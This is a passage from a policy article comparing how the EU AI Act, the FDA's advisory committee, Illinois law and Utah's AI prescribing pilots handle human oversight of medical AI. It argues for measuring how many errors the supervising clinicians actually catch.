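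A regulator could read the article more strictly, because it says people must be able to oversee the system "effectively". The regulator could argue that a system fails this requirement if trained supervisors miss most of the errors planted in it on purpose, and could ask the provider for results from such a test.

### Which medical systems count, and from when

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by certain EU safety laws and must be assessed by an outside body before sale. Those laws include the one on medical devices. An automated insulin pump clearly counts as high-risk, and so would most software that guides treatment. A wellness app whose maker claims no medical purpose usually would not.

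None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the deadline for products including medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The new deadline for AI in these products is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027.

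Article 111 can also give systems already on sale a grace period. In the original Act, the period lasted until the maker significantly changed the system's design, so a large update could bring an old product under the new duties.

### The FDA committee's imagined chatbot

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI for mental health. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The committee's advice doesn't bind the agency or manufacturers.

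The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a discussion that centred on a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy and would use it at home by themselves. Committee members wanted a clinician to examine each patient before prescribing it, partly to look for physical causes of the symptoms, and to agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse. They also wanted the prescriber to have information about how the patient used the chatbot.

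The committee favoured testing a device in steps before approval, starting with use overseen by clinicians. It wanted trials to report false-negative rates for safety events, such as how often the software misses a suicidal message. It also thought a waiting list, which the Therabot trial used for comparison, might not be a good enough control.

The FDA then asked about selling the device without a prescription. Committee members discussed whether trials should first show that the autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement. Such a trial would measure what the supervisor contributes, which the Therabot trial could not. For patients aged 21 or younger, the committee wanted continuous clinician oversight and noted that families and caregivers might need education about the device.

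Nicholas Jacobson told the committee that his team had monitored all messages in the Therabot trial in near real time. His description is more specific than the published accounts, but it does not include the length of the delay.

At the meeting, one member, Dr Liran, asked how to stop companies from meeting a human-in-the-loop requirement with too few staff. Chase Chick, whose company Gray Sky AI uses licensed counsellors to step in when a chat raises concerns, answered that regulations must require enough professionals for the number of users. Asked about reminding patients that a chatbot isn't human, another member, Tom Maddox, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome automation bias and that regulators may have to limit what non-human systems may do. His objection to reminders also applies to a law calling for supervisors to "remain aware" of the bias.

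Since the meeting, the FDA has continued to clear dosing software, such as the cloud version of EndoTool IV. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

### Approving an update before it exists

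An adaptive device may change soon after a regulator has approved it. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with its application. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks the changes could create. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness need a new review.

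Suppose the maker of Maya's pump wants to retrain its glucose forecast twice a year. The plan could allow retraining on new readings from the same type of sensor and age group. Each new version would have to predict at least as many low readings as the current one on records neither version had seen. If the current version predicted 950 of 1,000 lows and the new one predicted 940, the company could not release the new version. Extending the pump to a younger age group would fall outside the plan.

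The EU AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't require a new assessment.

A plan of this kind would have dealt with one weakness in the Tessa case, where nobody had to rerun the clinicians' tests after an upgrade. But tests of the software alone can miss how an upgrade affects the supervisor. A new forecast might predict more lows but do so later, leaving Maya's father 10 minutes to respond instead of 20. The manufacturer would find this only if the plan included a measure of warning time.

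People at the FDA meeting disagreed about whether anyone can evaluate generative systems as fast as they change. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, called evaluating a constantly changing system nearly impossible, especially with the agency's limited resources. Jacobson thought developers should do the continuous testing while the FDA audits how they do it. His proposal would require fewer inspectors, but the public would depend on companies to look hard for their own failures.

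### Illinois bars AI from the conversation

The Illinois General Assembly's 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions by itself, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may produce treatment plans and recommendations only if the therapist reviews and approves them. Companies may not offer therapy to the public, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

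The Act defines therapeutic communication broadly, including strategies for improving mental health, feedback on behaviour, and reassurance or empathy for someone in distress. Therapists can still use AI for scheduling, billing, notes and analysis of anonymised data on clients' progress. Before a session is recorded or transcribed for such a tool, the client must receive a written explanation and give consent. The therapist keeps "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use".

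Under a ban, nobody has to catch a chatbot's harmful replies, because the chatbot may not reply at all. But a ban also prevents good chatbots from helping people, and it seems to hinder research. If licensed therapists in Illinois ran a trial like Therabot's, they would probably break the law, because the chatbot talks to participants before anyone reads its replies. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposes a limited exemption for clinical research.

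The Act also has gaps. It exempts self-help materials that aren't presented as offering therapy. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so it is unclear how the Act applies to psychiatrists.

### Utah reduces the review in stages

Utah allows AI to do more, so far mainly with prescriptions. A 2024 law lets the state temporarily waive particular rules for a company and study the results. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began a 12-month pilot in which its AI handles prescription renewals for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

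The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how software handles prescription renewals. Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle or its label. The software compares this information with records from Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then decides whether a renewal is appropriate. Cases that are complex, contradictory or outside the guidelines go to a physician.

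Nolla Health began a second pilot in October 2026. Its AI can write first prescriptions for mild or moderate acne, using eight creams, gels and similar products, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Both pilots move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop supervision.

| Physician's review | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
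| Every prescription, before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| A sample | 10% | At least 10%, monthly |

The figure for Doctronic's second stage comes from Healthesystems, and the figure for its third comes from Fortune (2026). The Dutch outlet ICT&health, in *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor*, reports that physicians must review the first 250 decisions for each category of drug, which would mean far more reviews than the agreement's first 250 patients.

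Before each new stage, the state requires consistent safety as well as reaching the number. In October 2026, a physician still had to approve every renewal that Doctronic's AI recommended, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

Doctronic must report to the state every month how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how many a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It must also send excerpts from a random sample of cases, along with any complaints and any known harm from renewals. Harm may go unreported if a patient who goes to hospital doesn't connect the illness with the renewal or doesn't tell the company.

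### What 91% agreement means

Utah published the first results of Doctronic's prescription renewal pilot in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and the physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

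At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommendations to renew, and physicians would want more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving about 65 of them. In the final stage, those 65 would go straight to the pharmacy, and a 10% sample would include six or seven of them. That may be acceptable if the missing information rarely matters. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says that Doctronic had rated the disagreements no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

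The 91% measures how often physicians agreed with the AI, not how often they caught its errors. A physician who approved everything without reading it would have an agreement rate of 100%. The reviewers also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily overlook a question it had failed to ask, as with g-AMIE's interviews.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation for the medical board, offers a better comparison by reporting that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This suggests that many of the disagreements were differences of opinion among competent doctors. The doctors could still all have missed the same problems, especially if they had seen the AI's recommendation first.

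The stages may also be too short to reveal rare dangers. If a renewal would seriously harm one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such case would be 78% among the first 250 patients and about 29% among the first 1,250.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and effectiveness of a drug at every refill, and that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on a poor treatment for months or years.

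The state refused the next day, arguing that the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician reviewed every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026)). The state took the presence of a reviewer as proof that the review works, but the physicians in Biro's experiment also reviewed every message and missed most of the planted errors.

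The state's stronger arguments were that the AI's scope was restricted and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, tightened the requirements on health records and continuity of care, and removed two drugs from the list. Nolla met with the board before its pilot was approved, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the review of its prescriptions.

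Utah approved two other pilots in October. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes an exercise program for pelvic floor problems and another refill service, August AI, which screens patients for suicidal thoughts. At first, licensed professionals will review the AI's exercise plans and refills. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) adds that the state will use outside evaluators and has signed agreements with two large health systems to test AI tools and report their findings.

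### One depression chatbot under three sets of rules

A therapist might offer adults with depression a chatbot to use between appointments. The chatbot writes its own replies, and a classifier alerts the therapist to messages that suggest suicidal thoughts. If the classifier detects 95% of these messages and the therapist opens 60% of the alerts within an hour, she will see 57% of the messages in that time (0.95 × 0.6). The rules differ on which of these numbers someone has to know.

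**In the EU**, a chatbot that claims to treat depression would be a medical device and probably high-risk. From August 2028, the company would have to explain the classifier's limits and give the therapist a way to pause the chatbot. The chatbot would have to halt in a safe state, and a blank screen could leave someone in danger without help, so the pause should bring up a crisis line. The clinic would have to assign a competent therapist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act also has requirements on accuracy and risk management. Those should lead the company to measure the 95%, but Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to measure the 60%.

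**In Illinois**, the therapist could not offer the chatbot, even if they read every reply afterwards, because its replies are therapeutic communication. The alerts might also be unlawful, since a classifier that screens for suicidal thoughts arguably detects a mental state. The company could try removing the therapist and selling the chatbot as self-help, but a chatbot that converses about depression may not qualify for that exemption. If it did, people could use the chatbot, but nobody would supervise it or receive its alerts.

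**The FDA** would review the chatbot as a device if the company claimed that it treats depression. If the agency followed its committee's advice, the company would have to report how many crises the classifier misses, and the patient would need an emergency plan. The 60% figure would matter to that plan, but the committee's summaries don't mention measuring how quickly clinicians respond. A company could avoid much of this by claiming only to support wellness. At the meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI argued that wellness products like its chatbot Ash can remain low-risk under existing guidance. Zuckerman replied, in effect, that the categories overlap because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

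### Proof of detection, or only a supervisor

| Rules | What they ask for in a supervisor | Evidence about missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority, and the means to override and stop | No detection rate |
| Illinois | A licence, and approval of AI-written plans | No detection rate |
| FDA committee's advice | Evaluation before prescribing, a plan for escalation, and early testing under clinicians | The device's false-negative rate |
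| Utah's Doctronic agreement | A physician's review, reduced in stages | Agreement rates, complaints and known harm |

The FDA committee comes closest to requiring proof that human supervision works, but its false-negative rate measures the software's errors, not the reviewers'. Utah collects the most data about its reviewers and could easily test them. During the first stage, the state could mix 25 invented renewal requests with the real ones, each containing a reason why renewal would be dangerous, and count how many the physicians approve. If they stopped all 25, their true miss rate would probably be below about 11%. The test would put no patients at risk, and the state could estimate how often physicians catch dangerous requests before deciding how much review to remove.

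### The case for mandatory review

One argument for requiring human review is that a clinician can notice problems beyond the question on the screen. In a letter about the Utah pilot, the American College of Physicians says a refill request may be a chance to identify a worsening condition or a drug complication. It opposes letting AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time, and adds that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, warns in Fortune's report that even a small error rate can cause real harm when a system treats many people.

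Review also produces evidence. Utah knows that physicians wanted more information in 9% of recommended renewals only because physicians looked at them. Licensed reviewers also have a reason to be careful, because patients can complain about them and a board can discipline them.

### The case that review shifts liability

The opposing argument is that a signature shifts blame to a clinician who had little chance of seeing the error. Illinois holds therapists fully responsible for the output of the AI tools it permits, although they can't inspect how a note-writing program works. Andrew Trister of Verily told the FDA committee that liability usually falls on those who deploy AI, because technology companies lack malpractice frameworks. Jacobson thought developers should bear the main responsibility when a tool directly causes harm.

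Companies also benefit from a rule that requires only a reviewer. They can advertise that they have human reviewers, employ too few of them, and cite a reviewer's signature when something goes wrong. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

Utah tried to avoid putting this burden on clinicians. Each renewal needs a named prescriber, and the state agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for filling that role. Patients can still sue the company, which says it has malpractice insurance covering the AI. But the protection from discipline applies only if the clinician doesn't interact directly with the patient or another health professional. A clinician who phones the patient to check a doubtful answer is practising medicine in the ordinary way and can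 face discipline for it. The rule is defensible, but it makes calling the patient legally riskier for the clinician than not calling.

Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 renewals, 1% of them are wrong, and the clinicians reviewing them catch a third of the errors, as in Biro's experiment. Review would protect about 33 patients, while another 67 would receive a wrong renewal that a clinician had approved. The claim that review shifts liability without protecting anyone is therefore exaggerated, but clinicians would carry the blame for twice as many errors as they prevented. If they also wrongly held up 1% of the correct renewals, 99 patients would wait for medicine they needed.

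With a detection rate of 90%, the same review would stop 90 errors and miss 10, and holding the reviewer responsible for those 10 would be much fairer. A planted-error test could therefore inform liability as well as safety. If most trained reviewers miss a certain kind of error under normal working conditions, a court or licensing board has good reason to look first at the company that built the system and the clinic that set the workload.
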